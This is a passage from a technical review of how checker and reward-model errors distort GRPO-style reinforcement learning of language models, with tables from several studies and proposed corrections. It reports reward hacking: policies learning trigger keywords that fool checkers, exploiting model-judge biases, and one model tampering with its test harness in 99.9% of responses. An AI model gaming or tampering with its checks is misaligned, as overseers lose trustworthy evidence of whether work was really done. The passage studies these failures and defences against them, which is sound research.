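Cai and colleagues also propose a correction that needs only the false negative rate. It replaces GRPO's advantages with a weight of $\rho^-$ for each accepted response and $\rho^- - 1$ for each rejected one. In the running example, these weights are +0.2 and −0.8. The weight of a correct response then averages $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$, and that of a wrong response averages $0.1 \times 0.2 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = -0.7$, which is $-J$. On average, the update points in the same direction as it would with a perfect checker, but is 0.7 times as large.

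These weights are the observed reward minus a constant baseline, $1-\rho^-$, so the false negative rate only sets the baseline. Subtracting a constant never changes the average gradient, so under random error any constant would give the right direction, as would the raw observed reward. The biggest change is that the method drops GRPO's group mean and standard deviation. When all eight responses in a group are rejected, each now gets a weight of −0.8, whereas GRPO would skip the group.

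Cai and colleagues tested the method on a real rule-based checker by having TinyV, the small model judge, re-examine a sample of the checker's rejections. One version simply changed the reward whenever TinyV overturned a rejection. Another used the overturned rejections to estimate $\rho^-$ and then applied the forward weights. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based rewards | Overturned rejections | Forward correction |
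|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction beat rule-based rewards by 1.4 to 2.4 points on every model, but the gain may not have come from correcting for false negatives. Using TinyV to overturn wrongful rejections removes false negatives directly, yet it did worse than rule-based rewards on three of the four models, perhaps because TinyV also accepted some wrong answers. Much of the forward correction's gain could come from its different weighting, particularly the penalty for groups in which the checker rejected every response. Training with perfect rewards and the same weights would help separate the two explanations.

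#### Where the error rates come from

Both the backward correction and noise-corrected GRPO need $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$, and estimating these rates requires responses whose correctness is already known. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the GSM8K training problems, about 1,494, and altered numbers in half of the correct solutions to create wrong ones. By their bound, 747 examples of each kind determine $J$ to within about 0.108 with 95% confidence. For the two reward models in the GSM8K table, that is an error of up to 23.5% and 18.4%. They measured one pair of rates for all prompts before training, so the estimates can become inaccurate as the policy changes.

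Cai and colleagues tested both corrections with wrong estimates of the error rates, using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and true rates of 0.1 and 0.2. The backward correction still worked when the estimates were too low but did worse when they were too high, because the estimated $J$ in the denominator became too small. The forward correction's results barely changed as the assumed $\rho^-$ varied from 0.1 to 0.3, as expected if $\rho^-$ only sets a baseline.

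They also tested errors that weren't random. The checker accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of correct ones in ordinary formats, but rejected 45% of correct ones in riskier formats, such as answers without a box. A given response always received the same verdict. $J$ was at least 0.35 for every format, so the equation for random errors predicts slow improvement. Instead, uncorrected training lowered average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%. The backward and forward corrections reached 31.2% and 31.9%, even though a correction based on average rates can't remove a difference between formats.

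## What happens when the policy can learn to trigger a reward error

When false positives are systematic rather than random, a fixed checker's false positive rate can rise during training, because the policy can learn to produce the feature that triggers them.

### How a false positive spreads

Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and also any wrong answer that contains a certain phrase. In a group of eight, two answers are correct, one wrong answer contains the phrase, and the other five are wrong and don't contain it. A perfect checker would give the answer with the phrase an advantage of −0.58. This checker gives it +1.29, and the advantage of the two correct answers drops from +1.73 to the same value. The update then raises the probability of every token in the wrong answer, including the phrase.

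As the policy uses the phrase more often, a later group might have two correct answers, five wrong ones with the phrase and one wrong one without it. The seven accepted answers each get an advantage of +0.38, and the rejected one gets −2.65. Once the checker accepts all eight answers, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing more from that prompt.

Correct answers without the phrase still earn 1 in this example, so they never fall below the group mean. They can become rarer anyway, because the probabilities of all responses sum to one and the probability of wrong answers with the phrase may grow faster. If the checker also rejects some correct answers, those fall below the mean. Correct answers can also fall below the mean with graded rewards if the phrase earns more than correctness does.

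An error rate measured before training can't predict what happens once the policy learns to trigger the error. If 1% of the untrained policy's wrong answers contain the phrase, $\rho^+$ is 0.01 and $J$ is 0.99, which looks excellent. An audit of 100 wrong answers would have a 37% chance of missing the phrase. If the phrase later appears in 90% of wrong answers, $\rho^+$ is 0.9 and $J$ is 0.1. A checker that accepts 1% of wrong answers at random would start with the same error rate and keep it throughout training.

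### Delay, plateau and collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors of this kind to an otherwise exact checker to test how training responds. They used DAPO to train two base models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps on adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each step used four responses to each of 64 new problems. The exact checker, without the added errors, scored the same responses to give an oracle reward, which training didn't use.

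The built-in errors included random flips, rejecting correct answers in a certain format, accepting answers close to the right one, and accepting any response containing a keyword. The table shows accuracy on 500 new problems.

| Error in the training reward | Qwen, pass@1 | Qwen, pass@16 | OLMo, pass@1 | OLMo, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 86.2% | 16.2% | 75.8% |
| None | 85.6% | 91.0% | 93.5% | 96.2% |
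| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 89.2% | 87.4% | 92.8% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 89.4% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 88.8% | 93.0% | 95.2% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 87.4% | 54.3% | 70.4% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 90.0% | 54.3% | 82.6% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 21.2% |

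Egashira and colleagues sort the outcomes into three kinds. In a delay, the oracle reward lags behind that of a run with correct rewards but ends up similar. In a plateau, it rises and then levels off too low. In a collapse, it eventually falls, usually to a very low level.

Random errors and systematic false negatives delayed learning. When the checker rejected a common format, the policy first stopped using the format and then learned normally. But OLMo's run with 50% random rejections was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps, so "delay" understates the effect in that run.

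An extreme version of the checker rejected every response in English, which at first meant nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its responses. Both then improved at arithmetic. But a policy can't get around every false negative this way. For example, if the checker rejects every answer in one subject area, the policy gets no useful signal there whatever it writes.

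When the checker accepted nearly correct answers, performance plateaued. By about step 50, it was accepting almost every wrong answer, so most groups had identical rewards and gave the model little to learn from. The plateaus represent less improvement than they seem to, because untrained Qwen already scored 53.3% at a lower sampling temperature, which favours its most likely tokens. With this checker, OLMo's pass@1 more than tripled, but its pass@16 ended below its starting value.

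The "python" checker produced a collapse, which the equation for random errors can't explain. None of the checkers with false positives rejected a correct answer, so $J$ never fell below zero.

A comparison of two tolerance rules shows most directly that the initial error rate is a poor guide to training outcomes. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted wrong answers, keeping only those above the right answer or only those below it. The narrower rule accepts strictly fewer wrong answers but led to worse training outcomes, especially for OLMo. They suggest that a one-sided range pushes the policy to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

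The main patterns held across three random seeds, with two other algorithms, and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But the effect of a checker's flaws also depended on the model, and some patterns did not carry over to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions. It never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw triggered by that word had no effect. Accepting nearly correct answers had made the base models plateau, but it made this model collapse unless the tolerance was as small as 0.01%.

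### Why one keyword is worse than another

Rewarding a keyword can also change the rest of the response. Models rewarded for "Certainly" mostly opened with that word and then did the arithmetic correctly, but those rewarded for "python" wrote Python-like code, which they could not run, and made up its output.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage. For a feature $t$, let $S_t$ be the sampled responses that contain it, and let $A^*(y_i)$ be the advantage that response $y_i$ would get from the exact checker. Then

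$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i).$$

In a group with two correct answers out of eight, the exact advantages are +1.73 for correct answers and −0.58 for wrong ones. If a phrase appears in both correct answers and two wrong ones, its conditional advantage, the mean over the answers containing it, is $(2 \times 1.73 - 2 \times 0.58)/4 = +0.58$. If it appears only in wrong answers, its conditional advantage is −0.58. For a phrase unrelated to correctness, the conditional advantage averages about zero.

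To test whether this quantity predicts the outcome, they sampled 10,240 responses from untrained OLMo and picked out three-token phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They then trained a separate model for each of about 60 phrases, with a checker that accepted any response containing that phrase. These are four of the runs:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward |
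|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to lead to a plateau. They spread along with correct answers until nearly every response contained one, after which the reward no longer depended on correctness. For phrases with a negative conditional advantage, the initial frequency mattered more. "Reason step by" was common enough for training to reinforce it, and the model ended up repeating the prompt without answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was less than half as common. It disappeared as the policy learned to answer correctly, and the final reward was close to that of exact checking.

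The damage also depends on how reliably the feature triggers the reward error. When the checker accepted "python" responses only 80% of the time, neither model fully collapsed. At 50%, the policy no longer exploited the flaw, because a correct answer always received a reward of 1 and so had a higher expected reward. Features that are hard to produce deliberately also do less damage. When the checker accepted responses within a certain range of lengths, most runs were only delayed.

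Each phrase had only one training run, 18 runs stopped before the planned 300 steps, and single tokens showed a less consistent pattern. The measure also describes how the untrained policy uses a phrase, and that use can change once the phrase earns a reward. Calculating the measure requires an exact checker, which a developer with a faulty checker usually doesn't have.

### When reward rises while correctness falls

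In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derive a general condition for this kind of failure. They assume that the checker never changes and accepts every correct response, and that training follows the exact gradient of the average reward in very small steps.

Let $a$ be the share of responses that the checker accepts and $h$ the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of correct responses is then $p = a(1-h)$, and it changes at the rate

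$$\frac{dp}{dt} = (1-h)\frac{da}{dt} - a\frac{dh}{dt}.$$

The first term is the correctness gained as the checker accepts more responses. The second is the correctness lost as wrong responses make up more of the accepted ones. The reward, $a$, never falls under exact gradient training, so whenever the second term is larger than the first, correctness falls while reward rises.

The next step is to find when $h$ grows. Let $s_C$, $s_W$ and $s_R$ be the directions in parameter space that most increase the log-probability of correct, wrongly accepted and rejected responses. Moya and colleagues show that $h$ grows if and only if

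$$(s_W - s_C)\cdot(s_C - s_R) + h\,\|s_W - s_C\|^2 > 0.$$

The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour wrongly accepted responses over correct ones. The second term is never negative, and it grows with $h$ if the directions stay fixed, so false positives can make further false positives more likely.

The simplest policy has one adjustable score for each of the three kinds of response and converts these scores into probabilities. The condition then becomes $-1 + 2h > 0$, so the share of accepted responses that are wrong grows only if it is already more than half. The table gives this policy's rates of change per unit of training time.

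| Correct | Wrongly accepted | Rejected | Change in reward | Change in correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 60% | +0.094 | +0.079 |
| 10% | 20% | 70% | +0.069 | +0.018 |
| 10% | 60% | 30% | +0.077 | −0.002 |

In the second row, correctness still improves even though false positives make up a growing share of accepted responses. In the third row, correctness has started to fall while the reward rises as fast as before. In a language model, all responses share the same parameters, so the first term of the condition can have either sign and the threshold isn't always one half. Moya and colleagues ran small simulations in which 10%, 30% or 50% of accepted responses were wrong at the start. Correctness improved at 10%, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%.

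### Leaky tests that did not get worse

Egashira and colleagues chose their errors so that a policy could find them. Zhang tested the errors that already exist in MBPP's original unit tests, and fixed the main analyses before collecting the data. One set of runs rewarded programs for passing the original tests, and the other for passing the much larger expanded set. Everything else was the same, including the model (Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct), the 250 training tasks, the five seeds and the 400 steps of GRPO.

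Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the expanded tests, but ability was almost the same. On 292 held-out tasks, models trained with the expanded tests scored 0.20 points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Zhang had decided in advance that the largest acceptable loss was 1.5 points.

GRPO reinforced false positives, but they did not become more common. In 11.9% of groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the expanded tests, so all the positive advantage went to false positives. On the training tasks that a check before training had flagged as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others.

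A likely reason they didn't spread is that each gap is specific to one task. Unlike a keyword that fools a checker on every problem, a wrong program that passes one task's tests is useless for the next. Consistent with this, Zhang found that all 55 confirmed wrong programs in the most heavily rewarded gap were different, so the policy had not settled on one trick. Untrained models already produced the typical wrong output for 9 of the 11 gaps examined. Zhang concludes that the tests rewarded mistakes the models already made rather than leading them to learn new ones.

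That also explains why an audit before training worked here. Zhang sampled programs from the untrained model and measured, for each task, the share of accepted programs that failed the expanded tests. This share predicted where false positives would earn rewards during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

Two other small models also showed no growth in longer runs of 800 steps, with three seeds per model. The evidence is fairly strong for deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct, but for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct the test would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time. All the models had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer and wrote short programs, so a stronger policy might still find an approach that works across many tasks.

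### Degraded checkers scored against an exact one

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, found a task where one simple behaviour earns reward on every prompt. The model sees a request to use a software tool and must explain why a set of access rules allows or blocks it. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the target domain. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features determine each decision. The exact reward is high when an explanation cites those features and no others.

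Each run trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with either the exact reward or one of several degraded versions, while the exact checker scored every response. The table shows the exact score on 96 held-out cases, which was 0.731 before training. Each later value has a standard error of about 0.02. Where an entry has two values, they come from two seeds.

| What the training reward measured | Exact score after training | Features cited, start to end | Steps with no update |
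|---|---|---|---|
| The exact score | 0.838, 0.905 | 5.3 to 3.9, 4.0 to 3.8 | 11, 24 |
| Whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision | 0.667, 0.639 | 6.0 to 7.5, 5.1 to 8.6 | 68, 51 |
| How many of the relevant features the explanation cites | 0.692 | 6.1 to 7.4 | 75 |
| Whether the stated decision is right | 0.714 | 6.2 to 4.6 | 137 |
| The exact score, with each feature misread 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 | 5.8 to 4.3, 3.9 to 4.5 | 0, 0 |
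| The score based on a model judge's reading | 0.865 | 5.3 to 4.2 | 26 |

The rewards in the second and third rows don't penalise irrelevant features. The policy learned to cite more of them, which guaranteed a high reward and made the explanations less accurate. When the reward checked only the decision, nearly every response got it right, so rewards within a group were identical and 137 of the 150 steps changed nothing.

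Compared with exact rewards, random misreading caused an average loss of 0.21, about the same as the 0.22 from the reward that ignored irrelevant features. But the two would look very different to a developer who could see only the training reward. Late in training, the randomly misread reward averaged 0.515 and 0.346 in its two runs, lower than the exact scores, which would be a reason to investigate. The reward that ignored irrelevant features averaged 1.000 and 0.988 while the explanations were getting worse.

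Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues also measured how often each reward gave the worse of two prepared explanations the higher score. This selection error was 0.208 for the reward that checked only whether the features were enough. The selection error, whether the reward scored too high or too low on average, and how often groups produced an update together predicted which kind of failure followed. However, some of the prepared explanations were deliberately padded with irrelevant features, which is the behaviour the policy later learned, so the test might miss a flaw that nobody had thought to include.

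In ten comparisons with other software, models and settings, the reward that ignored irrelevant features always did worse than the exact reward, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But the gap was smaller than the original 0.218, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096, and none of the explanations tested accounted for the difference. Several rows of the table, including the one for the model judge, are each based on a single run.

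### Model judges and test harnesses

Model judges can also have flaws that a policy can exploit on almost any prompt. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the same phrase, which the judge accepted even though it contained no solution. In another study, 5 of 10 runs on MATH collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly onto outputs with no content.

When researchers built eight biases into judges for open-ended tasks, policies began exploiting six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Policies took longer to exploit biases that were less closely tied to the task.

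A policy can also trigger reward errors if it can modify the test harness, the software that runs a program against its tests. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, Phi-4-mini ended up tampering with the tests in 99.9% of its responses and solved only 1.2% of problems on the first attempt. Its early efforts to tamper had failed and become rarer before it found a method that worked. Policies learned to tamper most readily when they earned few rewards by solving the problems.

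This behaviour can also come from earlier training. In another study, researchers first trained six models on examples from a stronger model, and 1.2% of the examples contained tampering. Two of the six, both Qwen models, started to tamper within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Without those examples, two of eight models learned to tamper, and their true performance levelled off.

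### Defences tested during training

Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone can't guarantee a fix. Suppose that in one training run every response the checker accepts is correct, and in another some are wrong. If the checker gives the same rewards in both, the prompts, responses and gradients are also the same, so no monitor that uses only this record can distinguish the runs. For the same reason, no correction based on the record can guarantee fewer false positives without risking correct responses. This includes a KL penalty, because it uses only the policy and the checker.

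The proof rules out a guarantee, but a particular method may still help in practice. A developer who notices that most responses begin with the same odd phrase can reasonably suspect a problem. That suspicion relies on the developer's knowledge of what a good response looks like, which the checker doesn't provide.

#### Audits and exact checks

An audit establishes whether an accepted response is really correct. Moya and colleagues propose a method that adds a correction to lower the probability of the wrong responses found by audits. Before applying the correction, the method removes any part of it that would change how fast the acceptance rate grows. If the acceptance rate grows as before while false positives become rarer, correct responses must account for more of the accepted responses. The mathematical guarantee holds only if audits cover all the false positives that the policy produces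 and the correction is strong enough to outweigh the pull of the reward.

One test of the correction used Qwen2-0.5B on a digit-replacement task. The reward function checked only the last two digits, and every prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those digits. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the reward function accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when audits covered every accepted response and 95.2% when they covered a random quarter of them.

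These effects are large and were measured over five seeds, but the setup made the error unusually easy to catch. Before reinforcement learning began, the model had seen as many examples of accepted wrong answers as of correct ones. The main way to cheat was to copy the hint, so a small sample of audits would reveal it. Catching a policy with many rare ways to cheat would take more audits.

Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler approach, replacing the faulty checker with the exact one at regular intervals. Using the exact checker at one step in every ten was mostly enough to ensure that training was only delayed instead of reaching a plateau. For "python", this only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the exact checker at every second step.

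In most cases the policy kept using the keyword alongside correct reasoning, and the faulty checker's false positive rate still rose to 1. When every response contains the keyword, the faulty checker gives them all the same reward and so produces no update. Only the steps that use the exact checker still update the policy, which is why progress is slower.

#### Repaired tests, hardened judges and other checks

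Repairing a checker removes the error at its source. In Zhang's experiment, the expanded tests eliminated the extra 8.37 points of training reward. The 18 worst of the 250 test suites accounted for about half of the false positives. Repair made the reward more trustworthy but barely improved the model. The expanded tests also had faults, so developers need to check the repairs.

Gupta and Joshi describe a study that fine-tuned a model judge to reject inputs known to fool it. Over ten seeds, this cut the average number of false positives during GRPO from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets. A new search still found inputs that fooled the fine-tuned judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. The study covered only one pairing of policy and judge, so it's unclear how well the defence would work against a policy that explores more widely.

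Other defences target a specific shortcut. In a logic task, models listed the expected labels instead of inferring a general rule from the examples, as they were supposed to. A checker that also tested answers on an equivalent version of the problem kept the observed reward close to the true one. For the Phi-4-mini model that tampered with its tests, researchers identified a pattern of internal activity linked to the shortcut and reduced the advantage of responses that showed that pattern strongly. Tampering fell from 99.9% to 24.9% of responses, and the share of problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%.

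Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. No study has tested the gradient corrections for known error rates against such errors. These corrections assume that a checker is equally likely to accept any wrong response, which is false in the keyword experiments from the first step.

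## How scores from learned reward models distort advantages

Most of the errors described so far occur when a checker accepts a wrong response or rejects a correct one. A learned reward model instead gives each response a real-valued score. GRPO turns every difference between these scores into a difference in advantage, even when both responses are correct.

### How a reward model learns its scores

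Developers usually build a reward model by adding a final linear layer, the head, to a pretrained language model. The head converts the network's internal features into one score. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes two common ways to train the reward model.

One uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, labelled to show which is better. With $o_w$ for the better response and $o_l$ for the worse one, training minimises

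$$-\log \sigma\big(r(q,o_w) - r(q,o_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Under this rule, called the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted probability that a labeller picks $o_w$ is $\sigma$ of the score difference. Scores of 3 and 1 give a probability of 88%, as do scores of 103 and 101. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 3 can belong to a good answer on one prompt and a poor answer on another. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy's average was zero before they compared models. The loss also determines the size of the differences only loosely. If the labels always favour the same response in a pair, a wider gap always lowers the loss, so the typical gap depends on how long the model trained.

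The other method trains the reward model to predict whether a single response is labeled correct or wrong. Its score lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the probability that the response is correct. This estimate is meaningful for responses like those in the training data, but a score of 0.9 need not mean a 90% chance of being correct for responses the policy writes after hundreds of updates.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the standard deviation, which removes the arbitrary zero point and unit of a learned reward model's scores. This seems to make it well suited to such scores, but the division also removes information about whether the differences between them were large enough to matter.

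### Small differences become full-size advantages

Suppose all four answers in a group are correct and the reward model scores them 0.91, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.89. An exact-match reward would make every advantage zero. The table compares this group with one whose scores separate correct answers from wrong ones.

| Group | Scores | Standard deviation | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct | 0.91, 0.90, 0.92, 0.89 | 0.011 | +0.45, −0.45, +1.34, −1.34 |
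| Two correct, two wrong | 0.92, 0.91, 0.12, 0.10 | 0.403 | +1.01, +0.99, −0.97, −1.02 |

The largest advantage is in the first group, where the scores differ by at most 0.03. Ignoring the small constant $\epsilon$, the mean squared advantage in a GRPO group is always 1, however close the scores are. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, would give advantages between −0.015 and +0.015 in the first group and about ±0.4 in the second.

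Real-valued scores are almost never exactly equal, so with a learned reward model, GRPO keeps making full-size updates on a prompt that the policy always solves. The direction of these updates depends on whatever still changes the score, such as wording or length. If the higher-scoring answers really are clearer, the updates are useful. If the score differences are noise, GRPO still lowers the probability of a correct answer by as much as it would for a clear failure.

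There is a good argument for the division when rewards are binary. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, show that the variance of a prompt's rewards limits how sharply its objective curves. When the variance is low, the objective is smoother and a larger step is safe, so the division acts as an adaptive step size. In their experiments on GSM8K and MATH, the division beat both no normalisation and one shared normaliser at 1.5 billion parameters, but the three were statistically indistinguishable at 7 billion. The argument covers only how fast training can raise the reward. In the group of four correct answers, the problem is whether a higher reward still means a better answer.

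### Style, length and step rewards in the mixture

An added score, such as a brevity bonus, can push a correct response below the group mean. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) raise this problem for automated theorem proving in *GDEPO*. In their setting, the proof checker Lean gives +1 for a valid proof and −1 for an invalid one, and auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose seven of eight proofs are valid. Six of the valid proofs and the invalid one earn 0.8 for brevity, while the seventh valid proof earns nothing because it is long.

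| Proof | Total reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and short (six proofs) | 1.8 | +0.52 |
| Valid and long | 1.0 | −0.67 |
| Invalid and short | −0.2 | −2.44 |

The update makes the long valid proof less likely. A designer who wants short proofs may accept this when short valid ones are available, but not if correctness is supposed to come first. The conflict is most likely when nearly all the proofs are valid, because correctness alone then puts each valid proof only slightly above the mean. If half were valid, no brevity score between 0 and 1 could push a valid proof below the mean.

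GDEPO takes the sign of the advantage from Lean and lets the auxiliary rewards change only its size. It applies this rule when the share of valid proofs in a group is below a set threshold, so the threshold determines whether the rule would protect the long proof in the example. Yan and colleagues report an 84% improvement on PutnamBench, their hardest benchmark. The method also resamples groups with no valid proof and takes extra training steps on hard problems, so that figure doesn't measure the effect of the sign rule alone.

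#### A small reward that takes over

Lowering the weight of an added reward has no effect in some groups. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to act as agents in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. Success earned 10 and failure 0. At each step, the agent also predicted features of what it would observe next, and a program scored the prediction. The added reward was $\lambda(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$, where $\Phi_t$ is that score, between 0 and 1, and $\lambda = 0.1$ (unrelated to the $\lambda$ in advantage estimation). Over a whole attempt, these terms add up to at most 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success.

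When every attempt in a group fails, the task reward drops out, as in the case that *EFRame* describes. With $s_i$ for the unweighted prediction reward of sample $i$, the advantage becomes

$$\frac{\lambda s_i - \lambda \bar s}{\lambda \sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\sigma_s}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ cancels if the prediction reward causes most of the variation in the group. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were between 7 and 9 for each weight, with no trend, and success ended at 0% or 1%. Advantages could become this large because the software normalised up to 200 individual steps together, which allows values up to about 14.

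All eleven runs that kept both the prediction reward and the division by the standard deviation collapsed. In ALFWorld, the agents stayed where nothing unexpected happened, so they predicted almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks. Wang compares this to the "dark room" problem, a puzzle about why an agent that avoids surprise doesn't retreat to an empty room. Removing only the division brought task success back to the level of training without the prediction reward.

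These runs used no learned reward model, and the program scored the predictions correctly. The same algebra would apply to a learned style or step score, which would also add its own errors. The effect also requires the added score to keep varying within groups, because a bonus that every response earns in full no longer affects the advantages.

### Ranking errors and over-optimisation

A learned score can also change the direction of an update without any added reward. Suppose one correct answer scores 0.45 and three wrong ones score 0.70, 0.40 and 0.35. The mean is 0.475 and the standard deviation is 0.135, so the correct answer gets an advantage of −0.19 and the overrated wrong answer gets +1.67. If the reward model had scored that wrong answer 0.40, the correct answer's advantage would have been +1.41. One large error therefore makes the correct answer's advantage negative, even though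 the reward model ranked it above the other two wrong answers.

Such errors matter more as training proceeds, because the policy moves towards responses that the reward model overrates. Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2022. Human labels were too expensive for the number of runs they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. When they optimised GPT-3 policies against a proxy, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

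With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score in reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the initial benefit, and $\beta$ describes how quickly over-optimisation sets in. By this formula, the gold score peaks at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$ and falls back to its starting value at 2.7 times that distance. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, which makes the peak later and higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

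Random error can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, a rise of 2 in the proxy score still means an expected rise of 1 in the gold score, never a fall. The decline therefore implies another kind of error, such as the proxy systematically overrating certain features of the response.

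These experiments used instructions rather than reasoning problems, and GPT-3 policies that are old by current standards. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and prompts that included mathematics and code. They asked how the best achievable gold score depends on the number of comparisons $M$ used to train the proxy. Their theory puts the limit at roughly

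$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence that the policy may use. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimisation has no more information to draw on.

With noise-free labels, the best gold score rose almost linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$ as the number of comparisons, $M$, grew from 600 to 300,000, a 500-fold increase that raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted the data about as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues picked the highest-scoring of up to 8,192 responses or reweighted those responses by score, rather than training a policy, so we don't yet know whether GRPO runs follow the same curve.

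### Reducing the weight of fragile signs

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) assumes that wrong advantage signs often cause over-optimisation. Its method, SignCert-PO, estimates how easily a change in the reward model would flip each advantage's sign.

The reward model's score is $w^\top h + b$, where $h$ is the vector of features for a response, and $w$ and $b$ are the head's parameters. Under Dr. GRPO, the advantage of response $j$ is $A_j = w^\top(h_j - \bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the group's mean feature vector. A change to $w$ of length $\tau$ can shift this advantage by at most $\tau\,\|h_j - \bar h\|$. The sign is therefore safe against any change smaller than

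$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|},$$

which Ono and colleagues call the certified radius. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1 - \varepsilon_s/\Delta_j$, where $\varepsilon_s$ is the size of change to guard against.

Suppose two responses both have an advantage of +0.3, but their features are 1 and 3 units from the group mean. Their radii are 0.3 and 0.1. With $\varepsilon_s = 0.15$, the first advantage shrinks to +0.15 and the second becomes −0.15. So the method weakens some updates and reverses the most fragile ones. The developer sets the share of responses whose advantages it reverses, which was 40% in one set of experiments.

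Ono and colleagues tested SignCert-PO on summaries of online posts (TL;DR) and on general instructions (AlpacaFarm), again using a gold model as the standard. The table shows how often the gold model scored the policy's response higher than a human-written reference. The fourth column gives the best result among three earlier defences, which use several reward models, a modified reward model or a more pessimistic reward.

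| Task and policy | Before training | Dr. GRPO | Best earlier defence | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

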